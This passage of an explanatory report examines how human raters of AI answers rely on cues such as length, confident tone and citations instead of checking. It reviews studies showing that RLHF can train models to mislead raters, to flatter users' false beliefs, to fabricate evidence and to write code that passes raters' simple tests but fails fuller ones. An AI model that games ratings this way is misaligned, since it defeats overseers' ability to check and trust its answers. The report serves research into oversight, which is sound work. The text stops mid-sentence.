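Mistakes in code are more likely to surface after review than mistakes in most rated answers, because people run the code and may discover what the reviewer missed. If a rater accepts an answer about warfarin that gives the wrong dose limit, the company collecting the ratings may never learn of the mistake, so it would be even less likely than the software company to notice that its reviews had become less thorough.

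The software company is a single case, with unusually generous access to AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI research code on GitHub. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, yet about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use still got a formal review from another person. The rate was typically about 8 points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor. Among the most heavily automated accounts, which the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% to under 30%. More output therefore doesn't always mean fewer reviews, although a count of reviews doesn't measure how thorough they are.

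AI review tools don't seem to have removed the pressure on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that developers who used AI for reviewing had less trouble with the volume of reviews. Its interviews suggest that a heavy load may lead people to adopt these tools, so the comparison can't show whether the tools help.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, describes how AI has made plausible scientific work much easier to produce but not comparably easier to verify. Reviewers can filter out bad work only while the effort of verifying each item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within their total capacity.

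A group of raters can quickly run out of time to check answers. Ten people working 40 hours a week have 24,000 minutes in total. If they spend 2 minutes reading each answer and the remaining time on 20-minute checks, they can check 1,000 of 2,000 answers a week, or half. If the number of answers doubles to 4,000, reading takes 8,000 minutes and they can check only 800, or a fifth. This drop happens even if every rater is knowledgeable and works as hard as possible.

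### Hiring experts

If raters lack knowledge, the company can hire people who have it, and this is often worth the money. Suppose again that the warfarin answer has a 20% chance of containing an error and that missing one costs the company $500. A rater with no pharmacology might catch one error in ten with a 20-minute check. That check is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × $500, or $10, which is what the rater's time costs. If a pharmacist catches nine errors in ten, the same check is worth $90, and the pharmacist's time costs $30 at a rate of $90 an hour.

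Experts still need time to judge work, sometimes a lot. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare work by AI models with work by people in the same occupation, on tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Each comparison took over an hour. The main results used nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, which is about a year of full-time work at an hour each. They describe the process as expensive and offer an automated grader as a partial substitute.

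Companies may also pay experts in a way that discourages them from taking this time. *ProMedical* (2026) describes a project in which licensed physicians with at least five years of clinical practice compared pairs of medical answers against a detailed list of criteria. Each pair took about 30 minutes, and physicians were paid $4 per pair. The paper describes this as well above the usual rate for text annotation, but it comes to $8 an hour. A physician who spent 10 minutes on each pair would earn $24 an hour, so the flat fee gives experts an incentive to skip checks, as it does other raters.

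Experts also disagree, and how much they disagree depends on what they are judging. *MKA* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on professional tasks, reports that human raters agreed 99.8% of the time when judging specific requirements, such as whether a computed value fell within a stated tolerance. The professionals in Patwardhan and colleagues' study agreed 71% of the time on which piece of work was better. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians labelled whether a clinical decision promoted, violated or had no bearing on values, and pairs of physicians agreed only 59% of the time. That task had no objectively correct answer, so the physicians could disagree without being careless.

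The near-perfect agreement in *MKA* also required knowledge, because someone had to decide which values to compute and how much error to allow before raters could apply the criteria.

The same evaluators can agree on one question about a piece of work and disagree on another. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI systems on freelance projects, reports 94.4% agreement on whether a piece of work was good enough, after an average of 11.4 minutes. When evaluators compared two pieces and could also call a tie, agreement fell to 56.9%, although they spent 17.4 minutes. Most of the disagreement was about whether there was a difference, since evaluators chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. The paper predicts that agreement on whether work is good enough will fall as AI systems produce more complex work.

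The rate at which experts agree roughly indicates how often they are right, assuming that each comparison has two options, one of them correct, and that experts make mistakes independently. If each is right with probability *p*, two experts agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 71% then implies that each is right about 82% of the time. The majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, but would cost three times as much as one expert.

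The weakest of these assumptions is that mistakes are independent. If three pharmacists read the warfarin answer without opening the paper it misreports, they will probably make the same mistake and agree perfectly. Disagreement also needn't mean that anyone was wrong when quality is partly a matter of taste, as with the layout and style of the work in Patwardhan and colleagues' study.

Physicians sometimes disagree even about where a mistake lies. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), 86 practising physicians marked errors in step-by-step medical reasoning. Two physicians judged each case independently, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good by the usual standards, but it leaves many steps that one physician considers wrong and the other accepts.

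This also makes it harder to hold raters accountable for accuracy, because the company needs an answer key to audit them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, estimates that experts disagree with its key on 15.4% of the public questions. In a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18% after several reviewers had checked each question and its author could reply. It would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count as disagreement. A company that audited raters against such a key, using one expert per question, could penalise some raters for correct answers.

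Hiring experts therefore makes sense when errors have serious consequences and there are few enough answers for each to get the time it needs. It is less practical for the thousands of ratings used to train a reward model, and Beck and colleagues note that experts are scarce as well as expensive. They also warn that each expert's judgements often cover a large part of the data, so one person's blind spot can affect all of it.

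Knowledge can even give a rater a reason not to check. A pharmacist who reads the warfarin answer will recognise most of the interactions from memory. In the HSM's terms, this may raise their confidence to the sufficiency threshold before they open any sources.

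## What raters rely on when they do not check

A rater who opens no sources still has to enter a score, and can base it on the warfarin answer's length, steady tone and six citations. Each of the HSM's simple rules has a plausible counterpart in AI answers.

| Rule | Feature of an AI answer that could trigger it |
|---|---|
| Experts know best | The model's reputation, a confident tone, technical terms, citations |
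| Argument length equals argument strength | Word count, long lists, many headings |
| Consensus implies correctness | Several models giving the same answer, many sources behind one claim |
| People agree with those they like | A warm or flattering style |

This matching is an inference, though others have made it too. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) uses the HSM to explain why people accept AI output uncritically, and lists fluent language, an authoritative tone and a credible-looking interface as cues. Experiments are needed to test whether these features change people's judgements, preferably ones that vary the feature and keep the answer's correctness the same.

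### Length and tone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 participants a language model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The model had written nine explanations for each answer, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") with three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest contained only the statement of confidence. Each participant judged answers to 40 questions and saw one explanation for each.

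Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, they rated the right one as more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none (guessing would give 50%). The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, separated right from wrong answers about 75% to 78% of the time.

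Long explanations also contain more reasoning, and people may have been responding to that. But for most of them the reasoning worked much like a cue, since they lacked the knowledge to evaluate it and it did not make them better at spotting errors.

Wording also had a strong effect. People trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am not sure" least. This can mislead people when a model sounds sure but is wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that models often use confident wording for wrong answers, and that people relied heavily on such wording in every language tested, though to different degrees.

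Warmth can also affect agreement. In *The Decision to Verify* by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three of them. Half used a warm chatbot and half a neutral one. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. They could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some people checked every time and others never did. These results fit poorly with the cost-benefit rule's prediction that people check convincing answers less, at least for quick factual questions.

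The evidence on length is less consistent outside Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge a model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. Participants caught an estimated 54% of wrong answers of medium length, 25% of short ones and 31% of long ones. However, only seven answers were wrong, two or three of each length, and the medium ones may have been easier to catch. The low rates are more informative than the differences between them. The researchers planted the errors by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have caught them without looking anything up.

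### Formatting and citations

Public "arenas", where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, provide far more data than experiments. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning, adjusting for the other features and for which model wrote it.

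An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and an answer one standard deviation longer had 8% higher odds. Between two otherwise equal answers, the extra bold text would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 52.6%, and the extra length would raise it to about 52%. Such small advantages add up over many votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for all the features they measured, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, and one model with heavy formatting fell 48.

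Votes can't show that the bold text caused the wins. A model may use more bold in answers that are better organised, and longer answers may be more complete. Formatting also looks more important when researchers leave out other features. Bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when it was the only feature in the analysis.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes cases from real preference data in which the original raters rejected accurate, appropriate answers in favour of wordy or misleading ones. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, re-judged the pairs without seeing the original labels. The examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

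Citations are a cue that can also be evidence, as with the six papers in the warfarin answer. *Search Arena* (2025) examined votes on answers from models that search the web, and classified each citation as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim it was attached to. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.29), but so were irrelevant ones (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant association with votes. If voters had been opening the sources, the three kinds should have had very different effects.

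*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which people trusted answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, but trusted five no more than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. This seems to conflict with *Search Arena*, but the irrelevant citations there included some to sources on a related topic and some for claims that strayed only slightly from the source. People may notice at a glance when a citation looks out of place, but miss one that looks right and doesn't support the claim, because catching it requires checking the source.

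Experts seem less impressed by a large number of citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two AI answers to scientific questions and could consult the cited sources. The raters preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points. Length had no significant effect.

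Since the analysis adjusts for the range of sources, the extra citations that counted against an answer were probably repeated references to the same few papers. The warfarin answer, with six citations to six papers, wouldn't have that problem. In a second, much smaller dataset, annotators with or studying for doctorates penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Readers can see such a mismatch without opening the sources, so neither result shows that the experts checked them, but the results do suggest that people who know a field use cues more selectively.

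### Reputation and agreement

Developers usually hide which model wrote an answer, but a rater may recognise the model's style or know that the company is testing its newest model. In the closest experiment on labels, *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate how logical comments on news stories were, on a scale from 1 to 5. They told participants that the comments came from a human, an AI or some mixture of the two, or told them nothing about the source. The text was identical whatever the label, and half of the comments contained a logical fallacy.

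| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| None | 2.40 |

The label affected ratings only when the reasoning was bad, and sound comments received similar ratings under every label. People who saw one of the two trusted labels also spent about three minutes less on the 32 comments, or six seconds less on each. Trust in the source seems to have made them read less critically. If a well-regarded model has the same effect as the human label did here, its reputation will raise the ratings of its worst answers most.

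*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that on informative tasks, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when a majority of AI agents agreed. When the agents came to agree gradually, people could mistake this for accumulating evidence, even though nobody had added new information. Agreement between different chatbots, like agreement between two answers from one model, adds little evidence if the chatbots were all trained on the same mistaken web page.

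### When thinking harder does not remove the cue

These cues can influence even careful raters. In the heuristic-systematic model (HSM), a cue can add to the effect of careful thought, be outweighed by it, or bias it.

In one experiment, reported in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) varied whether participants considered their task important, whether the message came from a credible source, and whether its arguments were clearly strong, clearly weak or ambiguous.

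| Task | Message | What determined attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant | Any | The source's credibility alone |
| Important | Clear, and at odds with the source's credibility | The arguments alone |
| Important | Clear, and not at odds with it | Credibility and arguments, each separately |
| Important | Ambiguous | Credibility and arguments, partly because credibility changed what people thought of the arguments |

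If the second and fifth paragraphs of the warfarin answer flatly contradicted each other, a motivated rater would probably lower the score however many papers the answer cited. The citations could affect the score more if the passage on antibiotics said only that some "may require closer monitoring", because the rater would then have to decide whether this was appropriate caution or a failure to answer the question.

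These results favour the HSM's view that effort doesn't reliably remove the influence of cues. The ELM can explain the biased reading, since under it too a feature can influence people's thoughts about a message. It less easily explains why people who thought carefully about clear arguments still gave the source separate weight, though its middle range allows for some of this.

Ambiguity makes some answers hard to rate. Much of a long medical answer will look neither clearly right nor clearly wrong to a rater who hasn't opened the sources. Thinking longer can then strengthen the rater's first impression without adding any information.

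Two raters who both work hard can read the same four ambiguous passages and become nearly certain of opposite conclusions, even though none of the passages is evidence either way. For example, the first rater might start out 80% confident that the answer is correct because it looks professional, which is odds of 4 to 1. This rater reads each passage generously, as if it were 1.5 times as likely to appear in a correct answer as in a wrong one. After four passages, the odds are 4 × 1.5⁴, or about 20 to 1, and the rater is 95% confident. The second rater distrusts AI, starts at 20%, reads each passage equally harshly, and ends at about 5%.

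The content can also affect the cue, as it did when strong arguments made the Missouri students think the author was better qualified. Reimer, Mata and colleagues (2005), in *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion*, gave 100 psychology students an article proposing changes to their own degree. The description of the author had no significant effect on whether the students agreed, but the quality of the arguments had a large one. Strong arguments again made the author seem more expert, and this impression accounted for about 30% of the arguments' effect on agreement. The students may have inferred that the author was an expert and then applied the rule that experts are usually right.

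This analysis is partly correlational, so students may have rated the author more kindly because they liked the proposal. Reimer and colleagues describe a follow-up in which people read a website recommending a vaccination for travel to India. Only those who considered themselves less knowledgeable seemed to rely on the source's perceived expertise in this way. Raters with no medical training may therefore be especially likely to trust the rest of the warfarin answer because parts of it are clear.

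### Questioning a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people evaluating a model they knew was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants guessed, questioned the model (GPT-3.5) for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question and had no outside sources. The model's initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

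Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's initial answers. They moved toward those answers even when the answers were wrong, though less than when the answers were right.

The published figures imply that participants lost the four points because they changed more of the model's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. For the total to come to 71%, participants must have rejected the model's answer on about 103 of the 576 questions it had got right.

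In 40 of the 72 rescues, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both. Questioning a model can therefore serve as a check, though a weak one, because it wouldn't expose a model that is consistently wrong. In another 20 rescues, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, despite its earlier mistake.

Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, and this made no significant difference to accuracy. But they would earn it only if GPT-3.5 did at least ten percentage points better on other questions when it imitated their way of questioning, regardless of whether their own answers were right. Nobody earned it. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a company pays raters for correct answers.

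In the second study, participants could check the answers. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 UK freelancers through an online marketplace and paid them at least $840 each to work through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes, as long as the full check of the warfarin answer took. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

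The freelancers scored 74% without the list and 73% with it. After roughly 16 hours of research each, they were about as accurate as someone who had accepted every answer without reading it. On average, their research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The same happened with the later recruits, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. For example, a rater checking the warfarin answer could confirm that the first four papers exist and report what the answer claims, then become surer of a dose limit that none of the four mentions.

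The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that confidence rose. The questions were hard, and a layperson who researches them honestly may reach the wrong answer whatever they believed beforehand. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answers scored 73%, so seeing the answers first doesn't seem to have lowered accuracy much. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers, but two others were among the worst, and ten people are too few to settle the question. An experiment would need to randomly assign people to see the model's answer before or after their research.

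Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who used traditional web search were not. This is a correlation, but both studies suggest that looking things up won't help much if the rater can't tell which findings matter.

### When relying on cues makes sense

These results can also be used to defend relying on cues. If 20 minutes of research adds nothing to a model that is right 75% of the time, accepting its answers is the efficient choice. In the multiple-choice part of Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants overruled the model on 18% of questions. They were right on 33% of those, while the model was right on 39%.

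Simple arithmetic explains why deferring often wins. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right 75% of the time, and an unaided person is right 55% of the time, as in Recchia and colleagues' first study. If their mistakes are independent, then when they disagree the chance that the model is right is

(0.75 × 0.45) / (0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.55) ≈ 0.71

The person should defer to the model unless they have a particular reason to trust their own judgement on that question. Routinely overruling it improves accuracy only for someone who is right more than 75% of the time.

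Length and formatting can also track quality. Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted their rankings to remove the influence of style and found no sign that this brought them closer to the results of outside tests of the models' abilities. Some of the apparent bias toward long, well-formatted answers may therefore be a reasonable response to better ones. Confident wording can also be a useful cue when it matches the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements where the two agreed. People were then better at telling right answers from wrong, although their own answers to the questions didn't improve.

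But this defence applies better to people who use answers than to people who rate them. A user who always defers to a model that is right 75% of the time will be right 75% of the time, but a rater who does the same will mark every answer as correct, and the company will learn nothing about which answers are better. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study were less accurate overall than that rater would have been, yet they got the right answer on 38% of the questions the model had got wrong.

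The people who overruled the model in Steyvers and colleagues' study also look better if we judge them on how well they flagged doubtful answers. They seldom found the right answer, but they did slightly better than chance at rejecting wrong ones. The model was wrong on 61% of the answers they rejected, compared with about half of all its answers.

Cues stop working when they no longer vary with quality. If both answers in a comparison are long, confident and full of citations, the rater can't use those features to choose between them. A developer can also easily make a model's answers longer or more confident without making them more accurate, which becomes a bigger problem when the ratings are used to train the model.

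A rater would at least need to notice that a cue had stopped working. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can do this from experience. Participants answered puzzles about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

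| | Assistant with a record of being right | Assistant with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

The table shows how often the assistant then persuaded people. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted their trust well. Those who didn't were no more likely to trust the reliable assistant than the unreliable one. Trust mostly started high and fell only when people had evidence of mistakes. People had only five conversations, while raters may see thousands of answers from the same model. But without feedback, accepting wrong answers gives a rater no more reason to doubt the model than accepting right ones.

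## What training on these ratings rewards

When a rater misses an error, the oversight affects the score of one answer. If a company then trains a model on the ratings, usually by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the oversight can also affect how the model answers many other questions.

### From ratings to a trained model

From raters' comparisons of pairs of answers, the reward model learns to give any answer a numerical score. In the most common version, the *Bradley–Terry model*, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

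P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If 73% of raters prefer A, for example, A's score ends up about one point higher than B's.

The company then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this step. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(β*r*), rescaled so the probabilities add to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores.

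The reward model is trained on raters' preferences without their reasons. If raters like answers with six citations and don't open the papers, citations will raise the score whether or not the papers support the claims. The language model then learns to add citations, along with anything it learns about being correct.

### When polish earns more than correctness

An example with invented numbers shows how often raters need to check. Suppose a rater has probability *x* of checking an answer well enough to know whether it is right. The rater then approves it if it is right and rejects it if it is wrong. Otherwise, the rater approves 80% of polished answers and 60% of plain ones, whether they are right or wrong.

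A polished wrong answer is then approved with probability 0.8(1 − *x*), and a plain right answer with probability *x* + 0.6(1 − *x*).

| Answer | Approval at *x* = 0.1 | Approval at *x* = 0.2 | Approval at *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and right | 82% | 84% | 100% |
| Plain and right | 64% | 68% | 100% |
| Polished and wrong | 72% | 64% | 0% |
| Plain and wrong | 54% | 48% | 0% |

Correctness adds *x* to an answer's chance of approval, and polish adds 0.2(1 − *x*). The plain correct answer is therefore more likely to be approved than the polished wrong one only when *x* is more than one sixth. At *x* = 0.1, correctness adds 10 percentage points and polish adds 18.

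Training can turn a small difference in approval into a large difference in behaviour. Suppose a model can answer a hard question in only two ways, polished and wrong or plain and right, and starts out equally likely to do either. If the reward equals the approval rate at *x* = 0.1, the two rewards differ by 0.08. The trained model then gives the polished wrong answer 69% of the time with β = 10 and 98% of the time with β = 50.

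Polished, correct answers still get the highest ratings, so even careless rating pushes a model toward correctness when it can write an answer that is both. Careless rating causes problems on questions where polished answers are easy for the model to produce but correct ones are hard.

The value of *x* may also change during training. Suppose it starts at 0.2, where the plain right answer gets 68% approval and the polished wrong answer gets 64%. Training makes answers more polished, because polish raises approval at any *x* below 1. If raters then see less reason to check, as the cost-benefit rule predicts, *x* could fall to 0.1. At that value, the polished wrong answer would get 72% approval and the plain right answer 64%.

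The company might mistake this for progress, because approval rises even if the share of right answers stays at half. Approval is 58% when all the answers are plain and *x* is 0.2, and 77% when they are all polished and *x* is 0.1.

The evidence that polish reduces checking in this way is only indirect. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its model Claude. In the 12% where Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Finished-looking work may have reassured them, but Anthropic notes that accuracy may matter less for such tasks and that users may test an app outside the conversation. The study also looked at users rather than paid raters. Yazan and colleagues found that checking depended mostly on the person and little on the answer,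 which counts against a strong effect.

Raters could in principle learn from experience to distrust polish, which would raise *x* again, but Jones and colleagues' results suggest that raters would need feedback to learn this.

### What reward models pick up from ratings

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models for *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with a user's false belief. They took factual questions and added a cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models.

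On roughly 30–40% of the questions, agreement scored higher on average than correction. When Shapira and colleagues generated several answers to each of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of answers. On the other questions, where correction scored higher, the same procedure reduced sycophancy. Training on ratings can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on which answers score higher.

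Raters could cause this bias without being careless, for instance by preferring a supportive answer they know is wrong. But Shapira and colleagues also suggest that raters may share the user's misconception. Those raters will prefer the answer that repeats the mistake unless they look it up.

More encouragingly, their analysis implies that a few errors almost every rater catches can outweigh many that most raters miss. When the reward model can fit raters' preferences exactly, the bias depends on the average *log-odds* of those preferences, which grow very large as agreement becomes nearly unanimous. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the sycophantic answer in nine comparisons, but 99% prefer the correction in a tenth. The log-odds are about +0.2 in each of the nine and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average favours correction.

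Ratings can also be unreliable without being biased in any direction. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In four of each person's trials, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People noticed only 9% of these swaps. One person had picked a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the substituted answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". People had to rely on memory because the page didn't show the two answers side by side. Even so, a written explanation is weak evidence that a rater examined the answer before choosing it.

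Wu also trained reward models on an existing set of comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy on ordinary test comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, which a company could easily overlook. Reversing half of them removed all the information about which answer was better, but the resulting scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels. Raters who click at random may therefore still produce a reward model that favours long answers.

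The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of comparisons where the two answers scored closest almost destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. If close comparisons most need checking, raters who skip checks will make their mistakes where they do the most damage. Wu didn't test this, and the labels treated as correct came from raters who were often inconsistent.

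### Wrong answers that more people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to test directly whether this training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. It used two tasks for which the researchers could establish the right answer.

On QuALITY, a reading test, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it had to write a program that passed the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

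Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, made without a time limit. The other was trained on public votes on Chatbot Arena about answers to all kinds of questions. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues based the reward on how raters tested programs. In a pilot, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

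People then judged answers from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which. The reading raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had 3 minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programming raters were 10 students experienced in Python, who had 10 minutes per program and could write and run tests. Wen and colleagues had already dismissed candidates who were careless or blindly agreed with the model. They paid $3 for a correct reading judgement, $1.50 for an incorrect one, and up to $9 for a correct and confident programming judgement.

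| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but raters missed more of their errors afterward. The rate of missed errors rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 percentage points on APPS, a relative increase of between 50% and 62%. The point increases are often quoted as percentages. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed.

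Wen and colleagues also measured effort, which didn't fall. Programming raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Reading raters used the full 3 minutes allowed for both models, so we can't tell from their times whether they read less carefully.

The checks themselves seem to have become less useful. The original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The trained model's code also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made it harder to read, so raters had to rely more on tests.

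On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but raters found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often, which left raters with fewer obvious signs of error.

In the approval example, *x* is the chance that a rater makes a check that settles whether the answer is correct, so *x* can fall even when raters work just as hard. This seems to have happened with the programs. The experiment is good evidence that training can defeat the checks people make, but it doesn't support the idea that polished answers make people check less.

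### Was the test fair?

The time limits are a concern because the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words that language models process), or roughly 3,700 words. At 250 words a minute, a rater would need 15 minutes to read one, five times the limit. In the ELM's terms, these raters lacked ability because they had too little time. Many paid raters are in a similar position, but the results don't show how many errors people would miss with an hour for each question. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test raters with different levels of skill.

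The models were also small and are now old. The reading model was based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. A more capable model could be more convincing when wrong, but it could also earn approval more easily by being right.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem when they inspected the code. The language model saw only the beginning of each story during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore often couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise it because they didn't see the story at all.

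Chandna and colleagues then retrained the reading model with the general reward, giving both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and asked the model to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

It is less clear which change made the difference. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing text entirely explains the original pattern. They tested for a fall in accuracy, so a model whose arguments became more convincing while its accuracy stayed flat would also pass.

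Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so their results don't show whether raters would miss a larger share of the retrained model's errors. Even if they did, the model would make fewer errors. If raters missed 47% of errors before training and 70% after, as in the original study, wrong answers that raters accepted would still fall from about 24% to 20% of all answers.

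Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't consult everything either. This is a reasonable defence for the reward models, since one scoring the warfarin answer would normally see the question and the answer but not the six papers. The defence doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the language model, which could then gain little reward by trying to answer correctly. The reading results are best taken as showing what happens when a model can improve its arguments but not its accuracy.

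The critique weakens the programming results less. Chandna and colleagues found that the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they didn't retrain the programming model, and its reward was deliberately incomplete.

### Later experiments

Several later experiments are consistent with Wen and colleagues' results, though they don't test paid raters directly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. It also found more misleading language after training, including empty rhetoric, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with literally true statements).

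*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded in training only for changing a receiver's belief. With stubborn receivers, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, and fabrication was more common than with neutral receivers. If raters respond like these receivers, asking them to be harder to convince could lead to more fabrication unless they also check the claims.

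Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on school mathematics using an AI judge that saw each answer but no answer key. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Accuracy was low because Zhou deliberately kept the models from reasoning at length. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, so the effect wasn't specific to one judge.

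Zhou also gives a limit on how misleading approval can be:

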